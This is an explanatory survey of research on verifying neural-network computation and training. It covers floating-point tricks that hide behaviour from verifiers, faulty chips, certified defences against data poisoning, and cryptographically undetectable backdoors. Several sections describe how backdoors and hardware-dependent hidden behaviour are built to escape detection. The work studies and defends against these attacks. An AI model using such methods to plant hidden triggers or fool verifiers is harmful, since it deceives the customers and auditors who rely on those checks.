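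Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences, so their hidden behaviour depends on the machine rather than the input. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly on a GPU when it processed ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. They tested eight verification tools, one in three configurations. Every tool missed the network that reacts to the number of digits and the hardest of those that react to the order of additions. The latter behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, but they argue that a sound tool should still have flagged it, because another machine could add in the order that triggers the hidden behaviour.

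The bounds hold if the machine always adds in the same known order and the tool follows that order with the same precision and rounding. Integer models also avoid the problem, as long as their numbers don't overflow.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether a more cautious kind of certificate would leave enough room for rounding. Suppose the winning category leads by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of change in the image. Then no change smaller than 2/5 = 0.4 can alter the answer. The true safe distance is usually larger, because 5 is usually an overestimate.

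Murray tested a formally verified program that calculates such certificates in exact fractions. For normally trained networks, the certificates failed only for changes of about two millionths or less, which hardly matter in practice. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors about a million times larger while barely affecting accuracy. With weights altered this way, a digit classifier still got 98.33% of test images right, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of these certificates were false. For a similar network for colour photographs, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

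Murray calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and subtracts it from the lead. If rounding can take away at most 0.1 points in the example, the guaranteed distance falls from 0.4 to (2 − 0.1)/5 = 0.38. The new program rejected every certificate that Murray knew to be false, and it takes only milliseconds per image. For the normally trained digit classifier, the share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. For colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% with measurements from a more precise run. The method certified no images with 16-bit numbers, which are common in large models.

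The theory behind the new program has a formal proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, but the program itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray compared its real-number part with the older verified program and got identical results on three models. That is good evidence that the real-number part is correct, but Murray had no verified program to compare with the new floating-point part.

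*TAO* (2025) addresses the related problem of how a customer can check that a provider ran a network correctly. It accepts any result within set rounding limits for each operation and, in a dispute, narrows the disagreement down to a single operation. This lets the provider keep its usual GPU programs, but it does not establish whether the network's answers are safe.

### Faulty chips

All these theorems also assume that the hardware works. A chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, for example because of a manufacturing defect that shows up only under heavy load. This is called silent data corruption, and it can compromise a model's integrity without an attack.

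Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unplanned, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unplanned interruptions. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, and cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Six is far fewer than the hundred to a thousand errors that Peigné and colleagues expect in a run of this size, but Meta could count only the errors that somebody noticed.

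To see what undetected errors do, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud company had taken out of service. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that runs every calculation in a set order. All healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

In one test, the worst machine got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong, while three machines made no errors. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the errors never changed the overall gradient by more than 5.1% of its length in a single step.

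When Ma and colleagues let the errors build up while training a model with about 8 billion weights, the training loss looked almost the same on all machines, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. One machine worked perfectly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift. The weights drifted at a similar speed on most machines, however many errors the machines made, which suggests that training magnifies a small initial difference, as it does with rounding differences.

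Faulty hardware can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines answered test questions about as well as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, and changing the random seed altered at least as many answers as the faults did. But on one faulty machine, the loss rose sharply near the end of training, and the finished model got every question in a reading test wrong. The model scored 56% on that test before fine-tuning and 91% after fine-tuning on the healthy machine.

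### Checksums and repeated calculations

Checksums can detect some of these errors. In the correct product

| Matrix A | Matrix B | Product C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

the rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The checker can get the same numbers without using C, by adding up the rows of B (11 and 15) and multiplying A by the result: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turns 22 into 23, the first row of C adds up to 42 and reveals the error. This is Freivalds's check with a fixed vector of ones in place of a random one. Two errors in the same row can cancel out, and with floating-point numbers the checker has to tolerate small differences.

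When Ma and colleagues added such checksums to training, the method raised frequent alarms on only one of the faulty machines and few or none on the others. It also doesn't work with the 16-bit numbers that most large runs use. They therefore recommend repeating calculations. An extra machine could copy the work of a different machine at each step and compare the gradients. Checking 100 machines in turn would add about 1% to the computation, but it could take 100 steps to reach a faulty one.

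Close monitoring can also hide a fault. One machine made errors at every step when Ma and colleagues compared its results once per step, but very few when they compared every part of the calculation. The constant comparisons slowed the chips down, and Ma and colleagues think the lighter load made errors rarer.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in small language models during training to find which calculations most need repeating. Errors in most places caused a jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the part that decides which earlier words the model attends to hardly affected the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Their system runs this part twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. It checks the other parts for unusual values and rescales the gradients to limit the harm from flipped bits. With these protections, training took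 1.65% to 6.76% longer and stayed close to an error-free run.

These faults were artificial and temporary. A chip with a permanent defect might make the same mistake twice, and the fingerprints would then match. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) repeat a whole training step when an update looks suspicious, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. That method can miss the slow drift that Ma and colleagues saw, because each update may look normal.

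### Proofs get cheaper

Verifying TorchLean's GPU programs, or the compiler that translates them, would require a great many proofs. Writing them used to take specialists several years, but AI agents have made it much faster. In 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians who began formalising the proof in 2024 had expected it to take years, but dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days.

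The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. In early attempts, each agent lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems were still missing. One researcher occasionally told them which parts to do first. In a smaller project, agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised another well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days.

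A program also confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement, by comparing it with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib. Much of the code used in training has a similarly clear specification. A gradient program should return the derivative, and a matrix program should return the product within a stated rounding error. Making proofs easier to produce should therefore help close the gaps in systems like TorchLean, although proofs about code cannot prevent errors caused by a faulty chip.

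### Specifications for learned behaviour

Some learned models have clear specifications too. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car that a neural network keeps on a straight road in a crosswind. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. In their model, this follows if the network satisfies one inequality. Let p be the latest sensor reading, q the one before, and c the network's correction to the car's sideways speed. Whenever p and q are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the network must ensure that

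−1.25 < c + 2p − q < 1.25.

For example, if the readings are p = 1 and q = 0.5, c must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, so the network has to steer back towards the middle. A solver can check that the network satisfies the inequality, and a proof assistant can show that satisfying it keeps the car on the road.

This works because the road has edges and the model of the car is simple. For image classifiers, researchers usually prove only that small changes to an image don't alter the answer, which can be true even when the answer is wrong. On a physics dataset with 500,000 test cases, Murray's program certified 76.8% of the answers as stable in this sense. Of all the answers, 59.1% were certified and correct, and nearly 18% were certified but wrong.

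AI can help check specifications, as in the CLEVER audit, if somebody has already described the right answer. Murray had AI write the Rocq proofs but audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements by hand, and could judge them because they described known mathematics. For a language model, someone would first have to decide exactly which answers count as honest or harmful in every conversation. People often train a model on examples because they can't write down a rule for what it should do, and writing proofs faster doesn't solve that problem.

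## Certificates that limit what poisoned data can change

An image classifier that gives the same answer when a picture changes slightly may still depend on a few training examples that an attacker planted. A poisoning certificate proves that the model's answer for one input would have been the same no matter which n training examples were changed.

Adding up the records' contributions was enough to prove this for 17 replacements in the spam filter with 400 records, but that filter took only one training step. With more steps, a changed record alters the weights, which then alter the gradients of all the other records in later steps. Retraining on every dataset the attacker could have started from would give the answer, but there are far too many. If an attacker added up to 10 of 1,000 records, there are about 10²³ possible originals.

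### Antidote: decision trees

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces Antidote, a tool for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. The training program chooses each question by using counts of training examples to measure how well the question separates the classes. Antidote calculates with ranges for these counts instead of checking each possible dataset separately.

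In a small example of Antidote's analysis, the training data are 13 numbers, each labeled black or white, and the best question for splitting them is whether a number is at most 10. Nine of the numbers are, and seven of those are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. If an attacker planted up to two of the 13 numbers, there are 92 possible original datasets. Antidote calculates that the same question remains a best choice in all of them and that the share of white numbers among those up to 10 is always between 5/7 and 1, so the tree would classify 5 as white whichever dataset was the original.

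For one handwritten 7, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that the decision tree would still classify it as a 7 even if an attacker had contributed up to 192 of the roughly 13,000 training images. Checking this by retraining would have meant building about 10⁴³² trees. Antidote never certifies a prediction that such an attacker could have changed, but it fails to certify some safe ones because the ranges it computes are wider than necessary. Its proofs cover examples that an attacker added, but not genuine ones that an attacker deleted.

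### Deep Partition Aggregation: one vote per part

Neural networks are much harder to analyse than decision trees. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the analysis by changing the training, so that each example can influence only one vote:

1. The trainer calculates a number from each example and uses its remainder after division by k to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
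2. The trainer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All k models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The number in the first step must depend only on the example itself. If the trainer assigned examples to the parts in turn, inserting one at the top would move all the later examples to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

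Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 34 vote for "cat", 10 for "dog" and six for other animals. An attacker then inserts or removes 11 training examples. Each change affects one part of the training data, so at least 39 parts stay unchanged, and repeatable training produces the same 39 models from them. In the worst case, the other 11 models all switch from "cat" to "dog", and "cat" still wins by 23 votes to 21. A twelfth change can produce a tie at 22, so the certificate covers 12 changes if "cat" comes before "dog" in the list, and 11 otherwise.

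The same argument works for any vote. If the winner has a votes and a rival has b, then n changes leave the winner with at least a − n votes and the rival with at most b + n. The winner stays ahead if

n < (a − b)/2,

and n = (a − b)/2 is also safe if the winner would win the tie. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new example may belong to a different part. The certificate for the cat therefore covers only five replacements, or six if "cat" wins ties.

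The trainer doesn't need a clean copy of the data. If the dataset already contains 11 planted examples, removing them would give the clean dataset, and by the same proof, training on that dataset would have led to the same answer.

The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). For at least half of the test images, the answer is correct and provably stays the same after the number of insertions or removals in the last column.

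| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
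| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model learns from about 20 images and is right only half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time. A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are models, so more parts make larger certificates possible. This helps only while each model still learns enough from its part. For the photographs and traffic signs, more parts worsened both accuracy and the certificates.

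The certificates cover many more changes if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. Levine and Feizi certified correct answers against 392 changed labels for half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The vote was right 89% of the time.

For telling 1s from 7s, the certificate covers changes to as many as 5,952 of 13,007 labels, with an accuracy of 95.5%. A program first sorts the images into two groups without using any labels, then uses the labels only to decide which group is which digit. The result depends almost entirely on the images, so this certificate is of little use against an attacker who can change images too.

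### What to count as one change

A certificate that counts changed pictures is poorly suited to the attack on expired domains, in which $60 a year would have bought control of about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M. Replacing them all counts as 82,000 changes, and the trainer would need at least 164,000 models to certify anything against this attack. But the proof works for any assignment rule that depends only on the example. If the trainer assigned pictures by the domain name in their address, all pictures from one domain would go into the same part. The certificate would then count domains, and a domain with thousands of poisoned pictures would affect only one vote.

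Finite Aggregation, a later method from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), improves the certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least m clean examples to get an input right, then no training method can withstand more than roughly N/m poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If this is true, there may be little left to gain, because both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible certificate, provided that their models learn from as few examples as possible. The conjecture fits the table, since models need far fewer images to learn digits than to learn photographs.

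### Abstract Gradient Training: limits for every weight

The voting methods require the trainer to store hundreds or thousands of models and run them all for every answer. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses the training of a single model. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, calculates lower and upper bounds on each weight that hold under any permitted attack.

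1. Before training, both limits are equal to the starting weight.
2. For each example in a batch, the program calculates how small and how large the gradient could be for any weights within the current limits. It does this with intervals, like those that bound the outputs of a layer, first forwards and then backwards through the network.
3. It averages these gradients over the batch, assuming that the attacker changed the n examples that make the most difference. It makes this choice separately for each weight.
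4. It subtracts the learning rate times the largest possible average from the lower limit, and the learning rate times the smallest possible average from the upper limit.

The proof is by induction. The limits are correct at the start because the attacker can't change the starting weights. If they are correct before a training step, step 2 covers everything the attacker could have done in earlier batches and step 3 covers the current batch, so the new limits are also correct. After training, the program uses intervals again to bound the score of each class for all weights within the limits. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted attack could have changed the answer.

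Step 3 needs an extra rule if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, because a single example can have an enormous gradient. In the first step of the spam filter with four records, a message with 1,000 links and the label "wanted" would shift the weight for links by −25. The trainer therefore has to clip the gradients, which means replacing any value above a limit κ with κ and any value below −κ with −κ. If the attacker replaces up to n of the b examples in a batch, the average gradient for each weight then lies between

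(sum of the b − n smallest lower limits − nκ)/b

and

(sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ)/b.

Suppose a single weight is trained with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 examples and gradients clipped at 1. Replacing one example can at worst turn a gradient of −1 into 1 or the reverse, which changes the batch's average gradient by 2/100 = 0.02 and the weight by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can only remove examples or slightly change existing ones.

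### How the limits grow

The shift of 0.002 then affects later gradients. Suppose the error for each example is (w − a)²/2, where a varies between examples, and all honest gradients stay within the clipping limit. The gradient is then w − a, so pushing w up by 0.002 also raises the gradient by 0.002, and the next step undoes about a tenth of the shift. An attacker who replaces one example in every batch therefore can't move w by more than about 0.02.

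To calculate the upper limit, the program combines the highest possible w with the lowest possible gradient, although the lowest gradient occurs at the lowest w. The calculated shift therefore grows by about a tenth per step, while the real shift shrinks by a tenth. After 30 steps, each limit is about 0.3 from the true weight, roughly 15 times further than any attacker could move the weight.

For this reason, Abstract Gradient Training works best with large batches and few steps. The largest dataset in the 2024 paper contains about two million records of household electricity use. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on this dataset, making a single pass of about 205 steps with batches of 10,000. They obtained useful limits on the test error even for an attacker who could slightly alter every record. The gap between the best and worst possible error widened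 during training, and it was wider for larger networks and smaller batches. With a higher learning rate, the network learned faster, but the gap also widened faster.

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) also compared their method with Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST, for attackers who change labels. To get useful limits, they reduced each image to 32 numbers and trained for only three steps, each on all 60,000 images. Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models gave better certificates in every case, but they put the computing time for those models at about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for their own method.

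In two further experiments, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of existing networks. One network distinguished normal from abnormal scans of the retina, and the new data were scans showing a rare condition called drusen. They could guarantee an improvement in the network's accuracy only when fewer than about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in each batch had false labels. The other network predicted steering angles for a car, and its guaranteed accuracy fell as the number of possibly false labels rose. Calculating the limits made training up to about twice as slow in most of the experiments, but it increased the time for each step on the retina scans from 0.10 to 0.96 seconds.

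An exact calculation avoids most of the unnecessary growth but takes far longer. In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with ten weights on 128 points and let an attacker change one label. Computing the intervals took 2.2 seconds and gave a total width of 339.7. An optimisation program that considered the whole training run at once reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Its limits were exact, because for each one, some label change pushed the weight that far.

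### Fixed order and deleted records

Sosnin and colleagues assume that the starting weights, settings and data order would have been the same without the attack. Under the rule that Choi and colleagues proposed, changing one record changes both the starting weights and the data order, so Abstract Gradient Training can't certify anything about the run. Deep Partition Aggregation can still work if the trainer derives a separate seed for each part of the data from that part's own records.

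The limits also allow for n changed examples in every batch, whereas most attackers can change only a fixed number in the whole dataset. Those examples could all be in any one batch, so a certificate against 100 changed examples has to allow for 100 in every batch.

For deletion requests, the method can prove that retraining without certain people's records would not change an answer, which the company's weights alone can't show. If an answer has a certificate against the removal of any 20 records, retraining without 20 particular people's records would not change it. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a company could keep using its model while it waits to retrain, as long as every answer has such a certificate. The limits for removals were tighter than for any other attack they tried, because the program only has to consider gradients already in the batch.

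### Triggers and poisoned data together

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the training data and also puts a trigger into the input. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting certificates cover such attacks if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. Sosnin and colleagues write that partitioning methods cannot handle backdoors at all. The two sources differ because of that condition. A certificate for an input that contains the trigger proves that the poisoned data did not change the model's answer, but it doesn't rule out that the trigger would fool even a clean model.

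Abstract Gradient Training can account for both changes at once, but its limits soon become useless. For the retina scans, input changes of 0.009 brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50% even when all the training data were genuine.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe a certificate that combines voting with random noise. It sets separate limits on four things:

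- how many training examples the attacker changes
- how far the attacker moves the inputs of each changed example
- how far the attacker changes its label
- how far the attacker alters the input that the model has to classify

The attacker may replace training examples but not add or delete any. The trainer draws thousands of random samples from the training data, adds noise to each, and trains a separate model on it. The input to be classified also gets noise, and the models vote on its class.

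The certificate depends on how much the attack can change the probabilities of the possible noisy samples. This change can be measured with an f-divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q and a convex function f with f(1) = 0 is the average of f(P/Q), weighted by Q. With f(t) = |t − 1|/2, the f-divergence is the total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. For example, if the total variation is at most 5%, no class can gain or lose more than 5 percentage points of the vote.

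Suppose an attacker has changed 0.1% of the training examples and each model learns from a random sample of 100. About 9.5% of the samples contain at least one changed example. Without noise, the attack could therefore shift each class's share of the vote by up to 9.5 points, so the winning class is safe if it leads by more than 19 points.

Suppose the trainer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation equal to the largest change allowed in an example. The noisy versions of the original and the changed example then overlap, and the total variation distance between them is 0.38. A sample with one changed example therefore counts as 0.38 instead of 1. Adding up all the samples this way gives a maximum shift of 3.7 points, so a lead of 7.4 points is enough. But the noise also makes the models worse and reduces their lead.

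Rose and Oprea work out such bounds separately for each kind of noise and combine them by general rules, so a new combination doesn't need a new proof. They also use other f-divergences, which can give tighter certificates than total variation. They estimate the shares of the vote from a limited number of models (10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10), so their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, while those of Levine and Feizi hold with certainty.

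In a test on images of the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could change training images and the test image by a distance of up to 1, but not the labels. With 2% of the training images poisoned, more than 45% of the test images still got a correct and certified answer. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise without drawing samples, certified no answers when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. When attackers could also change labels, but not the test image, some certificates for the same digits held for up to 3.5% of the training images.

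The permitted changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of distance 1. Adding a typical trigger, a white two-by-two-pixel square on a black background, is a change of distance 2. In tests on MNIST without a trigger, limiting changes to a distance of 2 gave hardly better certificates than allowing any change.

### 250 documents in a language model

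The 2% of images in the test with 1s and 7s is about 260 pictures. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a similar number of poisoned documents, 250, was enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. This claim goes well beyond the sizes tested, although they also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

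If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant, their share of the training data falls as datasets grow. A certificate against 250 poisoned documents would therefore already be valuable for a language model, even though it sounds weaker than one against 2% poisoned data.

The experiment also shows that 250 inserted documents can change these models' answers to a prompt containing the trigger, so any certificate ruling this out would be false. A trainer who wants such a certificate has to train the model differently, because a more precise analysis can't make it true.

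With Deep Partition Aggregation, a certificate against 250 insertions requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Training them need not take more computation than training one model of the same size, since each document goes to only one model. But all 500 would have to run for every answer, and each would be trained on only a five-hundredth of the text. The results for CIFAR-10 suggest that this would greatly reduce accuracy.

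The models could vote on one token at a time. If every token of a reply has a certificate against 250 insertions, so does the whole reply, because each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. Each model would have to output its most likely token every time, or use random choices fixed in advance.

Abstract Gradient Training would have to allow for 250 poisoned documents in every batch. The trainer could relax this if the order of the data is random and the attacker can't influence it. In a run of a million steps, there is about a 97% chance that no two of the 250 documents share a batch, so the program could allow for one per batch and accept a risk of about 3% that this is too few. But the limits would have to stay narrow for a million steps, and in the experiment with electricity data they had widened noticeably after about 200.

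The voting method is more realistic for fine-tuning. A trainer could keep one base model and train 500 small LoRA add-ons, each on a different part of the fine-tuning data. The certificate would cover poisoned examples in that data, but not a backdoor already in the base model.

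## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A bank that buys a loan classifier can measure its accuracy on past applications, but this is unlikely to reveal a backdoor planted by the trainer. The trainer could then charge applicants for advice on how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. The backdoor hardly affects accuracy, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, and prove that for some models no practical test can reveal the backdoor, provided that certain well-studied problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem.

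### The detection game

The definition compares an honest training program, which returns a model, with a malicious one, which also returns a secret key. The key's owner can use it to reverse the model's answer by slightly changing the input. A coin toss decides which program runs, and a tester who is given the model has to say which program made it.

A tester who guesses at random wins half the time. Suppose a tester calls 60% of the backdoored models backdoored, but also 50% of the honest ones. Its advantage is the difference, 10 percentage points, and it wins 55% of games. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that works like the length of a cryptographic key. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every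 further power. The definition covers only what happens as n grows, so the bank can't use it to work out how large n must be to hide a backdoor from a tester with a particular data centre.

A black-box tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while a white-box tester can also see the weights. In both cases, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honestly trained one, or the tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

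### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The black-box theorem covers every classifier whose inputs have enough room for a digital signature. The backdoored model answers normally unless the input contains a valid signature from the trainer, so a tester has to forge one to see abnormal behaviour. Forgery is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

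In the spam filter with a weight of −10 for an odd string, anyone who knows what that input means can use the backdoor. With the signature-based backdoor, someone who reads the weights may notice that the model checks signatures but still can't produce one. Seeing many manipulated applications doesn't help either, because each needs its own signature.

The bank could train the model a little further to try to damage the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and stays unchanged under gradient descent. However, the bank would notice that further training had no effect, which would be suspicious.

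The theorem matters most for auditors who test a private model over the internet. FlashProve could show them that the answers came from the committed weights, but no number of test questions could rule out this kind of backdoor.

### Honest data and tampered random numbers

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier feature networks. They have a single hidden layer, whose weights the training program draws at random. Training then adjusts only the output layer, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden values.

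The malicious trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers look like ordinary draws from a normal distribution but contain a pattern that only the trainer knows. A small secret change to the input then reverses the sign of nearly every hidden value, which reverses the answer. The theorem applies when the network's scores are not too close to the boundary between the two classes.

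A tester who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers still can't recognise the backdoor efficiently. Any efficient test for it would also distinguish the patterned numbers from ordinary ones. Researchers know how to turn such a test into a quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Solving these problems means finding short steps between grid points, and designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on this being difficult.

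Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLUs. It assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few inputs and along which otherwise random data vary more than in other directions. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the tester's advantage in this version tends to zero, but too slowly to count as negligible.

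The Fourier backdoor is easy to steal. Its secret change is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any application. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an efficient attacker without the key can find even stronger manipulations of these networks than the key allows. The 2022 theorem guarantees that nobody can tell the two kinds of network apart, but not that the key gives the trainer any special power.

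### What a proof of training has to cover

This kind of tampering passes most proposed checks on training runs. The hashes of the data match, and a replay from the recorded starting weights gives the recorded result. Proof-of-learning includes a statistical test of the starting weights, but that test is efficient, so the theorem applies to it too. A poisoning certificate also remains true, because nobody changed the data.

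A zero-knowledge proof of training also remains valid if the trainer may supply the random weights as part of the private input. The proof needs verified randomness as well as verified data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to get it:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

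In the simplest version of the last method, each server commits to a random bit, then all the servers reveal their bits. The result is 1 if the number of ones is odd. One honest server makes the result random, as long as the others cannot back out once they see how it will turn out.

Choi and colleagues propose deriving the starting weights from a hash of the dataset. This would also stop this attack if the rule covers every random number the program uses. The trainer could still try billions of values for the one number it may choose, but weights with a suitable pattern almost never arise by chance.

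All of this assumes that the customer knows which training algorithm to ask for. But many customers hire a trainer for its expertise and let it choose the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it to future work.

### From one hidden layer to deep networks

For most neural networks, training starts with random weights and adjusts all of them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box backdoor in the starting weights could survive this training.

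Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks, but only if the first layer stays random and untrained and compresses whole-number inputs into fewer values. Later layers can be trained as long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor in these networks works the other way round, so that a change to the input that should matter hardly affects the output. In one demonstration, the network's output for an altered picture of an ankle boot was almost the same as its output for the original, and much closer to it than the output for another boot. An attacker could use this backdoor to hide something that a security system should notice.

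Even a tester with unlimited computing power has little advantage in detecting this backdoor. When n inputs are compressed to m values, the advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), apart from constant and logarithmic factors, so compressing 10,000 inputs to 100 values limits it to about 10 percentage points. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, but finding them is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. The malicious trainer generates the first layer in a way that reveals such a pair to them. A backdoored network therefore differs from an honest one mainly in what its trainer knows, which can't be determined by inspecting the finished model. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use, in which the trainer reveals the secret to prove that they trained the model.

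*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to obfuscated networks, which the trainer has rewritten to hide how they work. It also defines undetectable backdoors for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the result requires a strong form of obfuscation that is far from practical, and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits.

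*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers with many layers. Its proof compares the backdoored classifier with an honestly trained one with added noise, so it doesn't show that the backdoored classifier looks like the one training produced before noise was added.

These results rule out an efficient detector that works for every kind of model. A detector can still succeed against cruder backdoors, or against all backdoors in some restricted class of models. None of the results shows that a trainer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model by tampering only with its starting weights.

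The 2022 theorem also limits certificates like Murray's, which cover small changes to an input. A sound certification program must not certify a backdoored network against changes as large as the one the network's key provides. An efficient program can't distinguish backdoored Fourier networks from honest ones, so it must also reject nearly all the honest ones.

### Poisoned data can't hide a trigger in the same way

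An attacker who can only poison the data has fewer options than a malicious trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model learns from labelled examples a secret rule for recognising triggers. If training on 10,000 examples makes the model apply the rule correctly to new inputs, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training program and learn the rule too. The attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient program to learn.

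Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret factor, added up the results and divided the total by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. For Gemma-2-9B, the table shows how often the attacker's model and the defender's model classified new lists correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

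| Trigger examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 79% | 51% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's model memorised examples without learning the rule, so it got 87% of its training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

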